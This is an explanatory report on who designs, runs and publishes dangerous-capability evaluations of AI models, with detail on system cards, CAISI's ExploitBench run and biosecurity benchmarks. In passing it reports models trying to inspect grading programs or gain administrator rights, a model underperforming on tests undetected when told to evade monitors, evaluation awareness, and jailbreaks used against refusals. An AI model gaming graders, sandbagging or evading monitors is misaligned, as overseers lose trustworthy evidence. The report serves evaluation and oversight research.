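# Who Writes and Runs the Tests of Dangerous AI Capabilities

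## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and who takes part in one?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into software or guiding a novice through laboratory work with a pathogen. AI developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release. Government institutes, universities, nonprofits and specialist companies also write and run them. When a company announces that its new model cannot meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, it is normally relying on such tests.

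The subjects of these evaluations vary little between organisations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out on its own. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control of it. These tests concern alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intended. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a nonprofit that also tests models, found that biology, cyber and automated AI research were the most common concerns. Some companies also include autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other servers and earns the money to keep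 running.

### The forms a test takes

The cheapest form of evaluation is a set of questions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, for example, tests knowledge that might interest someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Such a question set is a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule that testers can run on different models. Benchmarks can also consist of agent tasks, where the model gets tools such as a command line and has to finish a job over many steps. A cyber range is a larger agent task in which the model attempts a multi-step attack on a simulated computer network.

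Other forms of evaluation need people to take part. In expert red-teaming, specialists such as virologists or professional hackers probe the model by hand and follow up on whatever looks dangerous. In an uplift study, one group of people does a task with the model's help, another does it without, and the difference in their success is the uplift. The Frontier Model Forum describes a version in which novices work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack.

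Automated tests run quickly but often give an incomplete picture of a model's abilities, while red-teaming and uplift studies take longer and reveal more about risk outside the laboratory. According to the Forum, developers can therefore start with the quicker tests. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that its developer already considers safe, that comparison may be enough. Otherwise, testers look for a bottleneck, meaning a skill such as wet-lab work that experts think holds attackers back, and check whether the model supplies it. A simulated attack makes most sense once no bottleneck seems to remain. Developers often run several kinds of test at once. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to METR, Anthropic combined uplift trials on novices with a test of automated pathogen acquisition and a public biology benchmark.

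### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do. For example, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores them by how far they get towards taking control of the program.

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has the choice. Lee and Brumley's audit of 615 runs shows what such a test looks for, although they did not set out to write one. They found 19 serious cases in which a model tried to inspect the grading program or gain administrator rights, and the test environment blocked them all. Some of these were attempts to install software, so the same log entry could record an attempt to cheat or just a search for a missing tool. Propensity results often need this kind of interpretation, more so than capability results.

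A safeguard test measures whether refusals, filters and other protections stop a model from giving harmful help. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran one for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), using 30 requests of its own with an openly malicious purpose. It counted how often each model complied, first when given the plain request and then when the request was combined with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are wordings that get round a model's refusals.

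The same tasks can serve more than one of these purposes. CAISI measured capability on ExploitBench using versions of American models with their filters switched off. It then tested safeguards by giving ten ExploitBench tasks to the versions ordinary customers get and counting the messages before the model or its filters refused. A reader who sees a low score therefore needs to know whether the model failed at the task or refused it.

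A low capability score may also reflect weak elicitation. Elicitation means using prompting, tools, computing budget and the removal of refusals to bring out a model's full ability. Small choices can affect the score. On competition mathematics, CAISI got scores 5 to 10% lower when it left out a short custom prompt from the developer.

### The roles in a test

A test's author designs its tasks and scoring, and its runner carries it out on a particular model. The other roles are funding the work, providing access to the model, and publishing the result. One organisation can fill all of these roles, as a developer usually does when it tests its own model with its own questions.

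Researchers have divided the process in similar ways. *Audit Cards* (2025) splits an evaluation into design, execution and publication. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, separate developing a test from conducting it and interpreting the result, though they concede that the boundary can be unclear. Some testers work out their prompts by trial and error on the model being tested, and in that case whoever writes the test needs as much access to the model as whoever runs it.

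The body that writes a test may not be the one that runs it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 joint exercise by the international network of government AI safety institutes. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. They give the EU AI Office as an example of the reverse, "execution without design", where a body runs tests that others wrote.

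Writing a test does not by itself make a team fully independent. In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, teams that controlled the design but not the computing power, money and model access were at most partially independent. Few organisations have all of these resources. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the capacity for rigorous outside evaluation as concentrated in a handful of well-resourced organisations.

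Thurnherr and colleagues point out that a company has a financial interest in tests that make its own models look good. An outside tester that depends on repeat business from AI companies also has a reason to please them. Public funding would ease both conflicts of interest, but the same researchers note that much of the expertise and data needed to write tests is in the private sector.

### First, second and third parties

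In first-party testing, a developer tests its own model. In second-party testing, an outside body tests the model, but the developer pays it or gives it special access, such as access to the model before its release (pre-deployment access). In third-party testing, an outside body tests the model without the developer's permission or money. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinctions, using the terms in-house, contracted and independent.

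Many other sources call any outside tester "third-party". A later report in the Frontier Model Forum series extends the term to assessors whom a developer brings in simply to add expertise or capacity to its internal team. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023, describes its own work as "third-party evaluations", although that work can depend on access that a developer grants. An Illinois statute cited in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315, also uses the term, requiring large developers to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit. An auditor whom the developer retains is a second party in the stricter sense.

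The term "second party" has other meanings in general auditing. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines a second-party auditor as the other side of a contract, such as a public agency buying software, or someone whom that side hires. It also notes that some people would call a company's hired consultant a third party. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), the second party can even be another team within the same organisation. A reader therefore learns little from the label alone and is safer asking who paid and who granted access.

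It is also safer to classify each test run, rather than each organisation, as second-party or third-party. Lee and Brumley tested nine models. They used five from other companies through services open to any customer, so those runs were third-party. The other four were Anthropic's, and those runs were second-party because Anthropic supplied credits for them and provided one unreleased model under a collaboration agreement. Lee and Brumley state that Anthropic had no part in the measurements or their interpretation. That is reassuring about the results, but Anthropic could still have withheld the access.

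### One score, several makers

In July 2026 CAISI reported that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had earned 21.4% of the available marks on ExploitBench. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has since been renamed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks, which include leading unclassified evaluations of national-security risks and assessing adversaries' AI systems.

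Lee and Brumley, not CAISI, wrote the test. Both are at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley is also at Bugcrowd, a security company that builds training environments for AI agents and works with some of the leading AI labs.

CAISI rebuilt the researchers' test in Inspect, free software from UK AISI, instead of running their program as it stood. AISI's *Inspect* documentation divides a test into three components. A dataset holds the tasks and the expected answers or marking guidance, a solver puts each task to the model with whatever prompts and tools the tester chooses, and a scorer marks the output. These components are separate from the model, so a tester can run the same test on another company's model by changing one setting. AISI released Inspect in May 2024, and it now comes with more than 200 ready-made tests. Many results come from tests that use Inspect but that UK AISI neither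 wrote nor ran. METR built its own testing platform on top of Inspect, the evaluation company Apollo Research replaced its in-house framework with it, and other governments have adopted it.

CAISI ran the test itself. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, whereas a closed model is available only through its developer's service or by arrangement. CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. Z.ai had provided access by publishing the weights, but it had no say in the test. CAISI tested the American models in the same comparison with filters off, a configuration that the public does not get, so their developers presumably had to cooperate. One set of results can therefore include third-party evidence about one company and second-party evidence about another.

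The people who run a test also make decisions that can change the score. CAISI tuned its version to match the public one closely, and left on a feature called AutoNudge. If this is the mid-run coaching that Lee and Brumley describe, it can raise or lower scores substantially. In their study, coaching raised the number of flaws on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the middle level of the scale from 13 to 22 out of 41, and cut the number for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8. They therefore exclude coached runs from their headline results.

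CAISI published its own score, but the organization that publishes a result can also be different from the one that ran the test. For example, the research group Epoch AI displays ExploitBench results from the benchmark's public leaderboard on its website.

The question of who made this evidence therefore has several correct answers, depending on what the reader doubts. A reader who doubts how well 41 browser flaws represent hacking in general would ask the researchers at Carnegie Mellon. Someone who doubts that an American agency gave a Chinese model a fair set-up would ask CAISI, and someone who suspects a fault in the underlying software would ask UK AISI. Counts of evidence also depend on how it is sorted. The GLM-5.2 score is university work if sorted by who wrote the test, and government work if sorted by who ran it.

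### System cards and safety frameworks

Most readers learn about these tests from a system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card or model report. System cards report the developer's own results alongside those of invited outsiders, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that the cards differ substantially in how they describe the outsiders' role and often omit details of method. Readers sometimes cannot tell from a card alone who did what.

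The card is usually based on a safety framework, a written policy that links test results to the protections a developer will apply. Anthropic's framework, in the version that METR compared, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy a CBRN weapon. A model that reaches the threshold requires stronger safeguards. Such a rule creates a continuing need for tests, because the company cannot know whether a new model reaches the threshold until someone tests it.

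METR proposed such policies in 2023, and the first appeared that September. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. By METR's count, twelve companies had published one by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. Lawmakers then built on the practice. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess such thresholds, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to define measurable risk tiers.

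The frameworks leave developers considerable freedom over who runs the evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from OpenAI's framework that provides for work with "third-parties" if OpenAI decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

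## What do developers test on their own models, and what do they publish?

Developers do much of the testing for dangerous capabilities themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos blocks fewer requests and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the current version.

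The September card has more than 200 pages. About 45 of them cover chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, the risk of misaligned behaviour, and cyberattacks. The rest cover topics ranging from child safety to ordinary coding ability.

OpenAI rates its models "High" or "Critical" in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports the company's first Critical rating of a model for cybersecurity. The rating means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High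 for biology and chemistry, but only GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High for self-improvement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests that inform these ratings separately from "additional informational assessments". A striking result on the second list may have had no effect on the rating.

Google DeepMind publishes its full results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards, such as the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The tests are based on its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement to work out how the model might help someone cause severe harm with CBRN weapons. It described the resulting estimates of harm as highly uncertain.

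### From a test to a threshold decision

Anthropic's testing for biological weapons risks shows how a developer gets from a test to a decision. Anthropic first chooses which version of the model to test. Training produces many snapshots, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Unless the card states otherwise, Anthropic tests the final snapshots, using Mythos to measure underlying ability and Fable to measure what ordinary users will experience. The card describes Mythos in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive ones. This inconsistency matters because any remaining refusals could lower a capability score.

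Anthropic then compares the results with two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. The automated tests for CB-2 include designing RNA sequences and predicting which variants of a virus's protein shell will package genetic material. Anthropic also runs tests with human participants.

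For version 5.2, teams used Mythos on two problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Each problem had 16 participants, and 13 on the first and 14 on the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5, a less capable model. However, no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that Mythos often overestimated how new an idea was and cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

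Anthropic decided that the model did not reach CB-2. The low feasibility scores support that decision, but the time savings are evidence against it. Both time figures are opinions, one from participants and one from graders, and neither comes from a comparison with teams that worked without the model. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know how high the numbers would have had to be to change it.

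When a score reaches the range that a developer has associated with a threshold, the developer still has to interpret it. In a test of automated influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for Anthropic's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and the targets were simulated people. Those objections are reasonable, but the company that discounted the result had also written the threshold and run the test.

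Developers can change the thresholds too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists revisions since the previous risk report to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is sensible as threats become clearer, but it makes decisions about successive models harder to compare.

### Who wrote and ran the reported tests

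*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) lists the makers of every chemical and biological benchmark in three spring 2025 reports, which cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are several generations old, and the list does not cover Gemini 4, but it allows a like-for-like count across all three companies.

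A benchmark counts once for each report it appears in, and subsets of the same benchmark count as one. Its author is "outside" if Reed and colleagues credit only organisations or researchers other than the developer, and "joint" if they also credit the developer. The developer counts as the runner because the reports document developers' own evaluations and Reed and colleagues name no outside runner for these scores.

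| Model | Benchmark | Written by | Author | Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology Capabilities Test, early version | SecureBio | Outside | Developer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LAB-Bench, three subsets | FutureHouse | Outside | Developer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, chemistry and biology | Li and colleagues | Outside | Developer |
| o3 | Virology Capabilities Test, early version | SecureBio | Outside | Developer |
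| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | FutureHouse and OpenAI | Joint | Developer |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | Gryphon Scientific and OpenAI | Joint | Developer |
| o3 | Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Gryphon Scientific and OpenAI | Joint | Developer |
| Claude Opus 4 | Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio | Outside | Developer |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench, four subsets | FutureHouse | Outside | Developer |
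| Claude Opus 4 | Long-form virology tasks | SecureBio | Outside | Developer |
| Claude Opus 4 | Bioweapons knowledge questions | Deloitte | Outside | Developer |
| Claude Opus 4 | Creative biology | SecureBio | Outside | Developer |
| Claude Opus 4 | Short-horizon computational biology | Faculty and Anthropic | Joint | Developer |

Outsiders wrote nine of the 13 benchmarks alone and co-wrote the other four with a developer. If each subset is counted separately, outsiders alone wrote 15 of 19, and the same four are joint. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote five of the 13, and one of its tests appears in all three reports. The evidence therefore depended heavily on questions from outsiders and scores from developers.

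The tally leaves out uplift trials, red-teaming, and everything on cyber and autonomy. Anthropic's September 2026 card gives a partial check on those areas. Its table of contents lists eight individual tests and measures of capability under biology, autonomy and cyber, and a section on external testing that includes METR's work on automated AI research. By the same rule, Anthropic counts as the runner of all eight, and METR is the only outside runner named. People outside Anthropic wrote at least one of the eight, ExploitBench.

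Developers now write some biology tests alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two that OpenAI calls internal and exploratory. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so OpenAI still relied on outsiders for the data. EUREKA-Bench separately scores the accuracy and novelty of prediction methods that the model invents in computational biology. A third test, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own.

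Other tests continue from earlier years or appear at more than one company. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biology tests, including the open-ended ProtocolQA that OpenAI had used for o3. It also lists AAV Capsid Packaging Prediction, and Anthropic's September card has a test with the same name. If the two companies used the same tasks, their results might be comparable, but a fault in the tasks would affect both.

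Developers' first published reports can also omit credit for outside work. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and two days later added a note on the Center for AI Safety's contribution to its virology evaluation. Anyone counting outside contributions on the first day would have missed this one.

### How much detail the reports give

Reed and colleagues wanted to know whether readers could judge the tests from the three reports. They used STREAM, short for Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, a checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

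- why the test is relevant to a threat
- how its makers built and graded it
- how the testers elicited the model's abilities
- how the model performed
- how people or other comparison points performed
- how the developer interpreted the results

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, which leaves 23 in the overall comparison.

Two of the three researchers usually scored each benchmark independently, and then all three settled disagreements. For Gemini, only one did the initial scoring. The researchers marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

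Eight of the 23 criteria were fully satisfied by at least one report, and eight more were partly satisfied by at least one. No single report came close to satisfying all 16 on any benchmark. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for its long-form biorisk questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

The missing details can change how readers interpret a score. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio's recommended version, published after OpenAI's report, requires the model to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, apparently a real improvement that did not show up in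 the easier format.

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with other Gemini models on six tests but gave no scores for human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison somewhat favors Gemini, because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

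None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. They gave no example questions, even for Anthropic's private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and no full account of elicitation. Developers may have good reasons for some of these omissions. Example questions could reveal sensitive information or leak into training data, and elicitation methods may help attackers or have commercial value. Reed and colleagues suggest redacting examples and sharing the full elicitation details with an independent party, which could then confirm publicly that the testing followed good practice.

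These scores are probably better than a typical developer's would have been, because the researchers chose companies that already published a lot. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might score some items differently. The study also covers only three reports from one spring, which cannot represent current practice. The researchers' overall impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time.

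### Why a result should mean that a model is safe

Another criterion was a clear statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion, and no report met it. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual benchmarks, and OpenAI had described using "indicative thresholds" internally. Neither explained how a different combination of results would have changed the overall judgement. Reed and colleagues would accept a non-binding, indicative set of results, published in advance, that the developer could revise later.

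Mowshowitz made much the same complaint about Anthropic's 5.2 card a year later, calling its assessments of small changes in risk "ultimately … a function of vibes". Mowshowitz also thinks this approach leads to good decisions most of the time. The worry is that if each model is only slightly better than the last, a developer that asks whether the latest step was large may never notice that the combined improvement has become dangerous.

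Mowshowitz did dispute one decision, about automated AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, yet Anthropic did not treat the relevant threshold as met in the card. In an amended securities filing dated 10 November 2026, the day after the models' release, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

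A further problem with alignment tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognises one. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during an automated audit. In 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card offers little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how far to discount a reassuring result.

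Anthropic sets out a fuller argument about the danger from misaligned models in its August risk report, making a series of claims and defending each one. It argues, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Critics can challenge each claim separately, but they cannot check the whole argument because parts of the public version are redacted.

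### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Reporting by other large developers has been uneven. In spring 2025, according to Fortune, AI safety experts criticised Meta's Llama 4 model card, which was about as short as the one Google had just published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) covers two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and describes safeguards as well as tests of the model's behaviour. METR's comparison included safety frameworks from Microsoft and Amazon, but a framework does not report how a particular model performed.

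*Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares seven developers' reporting as of July 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. For biology and chemistry, it rates Anthropic's reporting as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations, and Google DeepMind's as moderately detailed. It finds no such tests for DeepSeek's R1.

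An indicator like this shows how much a company has disclosed, but a company can list many tests and still explain them poorly. The result also depends on how the assessor reads the documents. For example, the Future of Life Institute credits Google with human comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Reed and colleagues found none in the June report. The assessors may have used different documents or versions.

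Companies also decide which models need a report. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because, according to Fortune, the company did not consider it a frontier model.

### The case for and against testing in-house

A developer can test a model long before outsiders could reasonably see it. OpenAI used Astra internally before releasing it. The model's hacking skills were strong enough to make even that use risky, so the company required it to pass alignment tests first. OpenAI also strengthened its internal security once it decided that Astra might reach the Critical level. An outside test just before public release would have come too late to inform either decision.

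Developers also have data they may be unable to share. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. These tasks are probably more realistic than invented ones, and they may contain confidential code. In these simulations, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and its full written reasoning, and discuss sensitive details of a threat without sending them to another organisation.

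Another advantage of an in-house team is that it can start earlier and repeat its tests whenever the model changes. SecureBio, an outside tester, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It delivered preliminary findings after four days and a final report on 13 November, four days before release.

The same case suggests that some of these advantages come from the developer's control over access. OpenAI gave SecureBio an unreleased version without biological safeguards, so an outsider can test a model's underlying ability if the developer allows it. SecureBio also found a weakness in an early version of the model, which rarely refused requests on SecureBio's test about evading screening when the separate filtering system was switched off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions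 with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection.

The main objection to self-testing is that the developer has a financial interest in a favourable result. Developers also train the models they test, and training on material close to a test can raise the score without making the model safer in general. OpenAI tries to limit this problem. In one set of jailbreak tests, half of the hostile prompts came from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training. It added that finding no failures in these tests does not prove that the model is reliable elsewhere.

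Developers do publish unwelcome results. In its September card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". OpenAI reported that Astra, when instructed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. Findings like these are fairly convincing because the company had a reason to prefer a different result. A developer's finding that a model is below a danger threshold is weaker evidence on its own. Weak elicitation could produce the same result, and developers often publish too little detail for a reader to rule that out.

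## Who wrote the biosecurity tests?

Outsiders from only a few organisations wrote most of the biology tests in the three spring 2025 reports. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, led the work on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for biologists, wrote LAB-Bench. SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety and has since written several more tests. A fourth well-known test, BioLP-bench, has a single author, Igor Ivanov.

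### Public question sets

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) covers the widest range of threats. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The researchers came from 15 universities, two nonprofits (the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio) and four companies. One of the companies, xAI, develops AI models, and another, Scale AI, supplies training data to developers. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. Three of the researchers acknowledge fellowships, but the paper names no funder for the whole project.

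Li and colleagues wanted a public test for "unlearning", which means removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model. A public list of dangerous questions would help attackers, so they wrote questions about knowledge that precedes the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two more specialists judged whether each biology and chemistry question was too sensitive to publish, and outside lawyers helped check the set against US export controls.

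The team withheld 122 biology questions as a private test. Two open-weight models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is some evidence that the public set is a fair proxy for more sensitive knowledge, though it comes from only two models. Expert scores to compare with the models' scores seem to have come later. Reed and colleagues apparently took theirs from a 2025 study by RAND, a research institute.

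FutureHouse designed LAB-Bench to measure how useful a model is in ordinary biology research, but developers borrowed parts of it for their risk assessments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) lists eight families of multiple-choice questions in the benchmark. Some require finding facts in papers, tables, figures or databases. Others involve troubleshooting a protocol, working with DNA sequences or planning a cloning experiment. The questions are public, and a few participants in that study found some of them posted in full online, so they could also appear in a model's training data.

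In 2026 several of the same researchers released a successor, LABBench2. It replaces multiple choice with free responses and sets its tasks in more realistic contexts, according to *K-Bench* (2026), another test of AI in science.

For BioLP-bench, Ivanov took standard laboratory protocols and inserted mistakes that would make the experiment fail, along with harmless changes. The model has to find the mistake and ignore the rest. It answers in its own words, and another model grades the answer. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes 11 laboratory techniques in the test and gives results for four open-weight models. The best, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 25%, and the others between 12.5% and 17.7%. All four date from 2025, so current models may do much better. xAI tested Grok 4 on BioLP-bench, WMDP and a text-only version of VCT.

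### How a hard question is made

VCT shows how test writers try to get beyond facts that anyone can look up. Its questions concern practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as an experiment that has gone wrong. Virologists wrote the questions, and other specialists reviewed them. The writers kept to methods that have legitimate uses and left out explicitly hazardous material. In the July 2026 version, 172 of the 279 questions cannot be answered without the image that comes with them.

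The answer format makes the test much harder. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect one. It gets no partial credit, so if three of six statements are correct and the model selects only two of them, it scores zero.

In this format, *n* statements allow 2ⁿ possible selections, so a random guess succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten, compared with one time in four on a WMDP question. Ruling out one bad option also helps less, because the model still has to judge each of the others.

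The next step was to try the questions on virologists who had not seen them before. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They averaged about 22%, even though the questions matched their specialities. In Zhang and colleagues' later study, novices scored 5.1%, even with ordinary internet access.

A low expert score can mean that a question is hard, or that specialists reasonably disagree with the answer key. Expert review reduces such disagreement but probably does not eliminate it. Leading models now match more than half of the keys exactly, which offers some reassurance about the keys, because a model that had not seen the answers would struggle to match a faulty one.

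When SecureBio published VCT in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, twice the expert average, and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities. The most recent results come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company ran four of SecureBio's question sets on Beam, its first open-weight model, and on 12 other open models.

| SecureBio test | Questions used | Answer format | Expert reference score | Best score |
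|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 107 | Select all correct statements | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | Select all correct statements | 31% | 61% (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | Select all correct statements | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | Free text | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

The VCT figures are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because SecureBio has revised the test and Reflection AI used only the questions without images. Reflection AI also left out closed models, which may score higher. The expert reference for VCT is the experts' own score, while for the other three tests it is a score that SecureBio says is above the typical expert's.

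SecureBio wrote all four tests, and Reflection AI ran them. The results are first-party evidence about Beam and third-party evidence about the other 12 models.

### Tests for agents

A model can describe how to do something and still fail to do it. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could complete three computer-based biology tasks. In the first, the agent designs DNA fragments that will join into a longer sequence. In the second, it tries to get DNA past the screening suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. In the third, it writes a program for a laboratory robot. Each task has at most ten variations. The agent has software tools and can check its own work, and a program scores the result.

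Five of the six researchers work at SecureBio and the other at Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They thank two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as well as unnamed "additional collaborator organizations." They withheld the prompt for the screening task.

For comparison, they paid biologists $200 per task. The biologists had a PhD or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of Python experience. They had up to five hours for each task and spent 175 hours in total. Their average scores on the three tasks were 33%, 22% and 20%. Every model that attempted a task beat the median expert, and some models earned full marks on the first and third tasks. Several OpenAI and Anthropic models refused the screening task, so they have no scores for it.

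The comparison probably makes the models look better than they are. Liu and colleagues point out that biologists normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand rather than by writing code, and some of the experts' errors were programming errors. The expert groups were also small, with nine to 13 people per task.

The researchers checked one result in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a robot that assembles DNA, while a human assistant described the layout and passed on any error messages. All three attempts produced the correct DNA. Three attempts are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that the model can do this outside a simulator.

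### Are the authors mainly nonprofits and academics?

Nonprofits led four of the five main public biosecurity tests described here (WMDP, LAB-Bench, BioLP-bench, VCT and ABC-Bench), and one person wrote the other. Such tests are commonly described as the work of nonprofits and academics, but universities played a smaller part than that suggests. Many of the people behind WMDP came from universities, while SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and FutureHouse led most of the other work.

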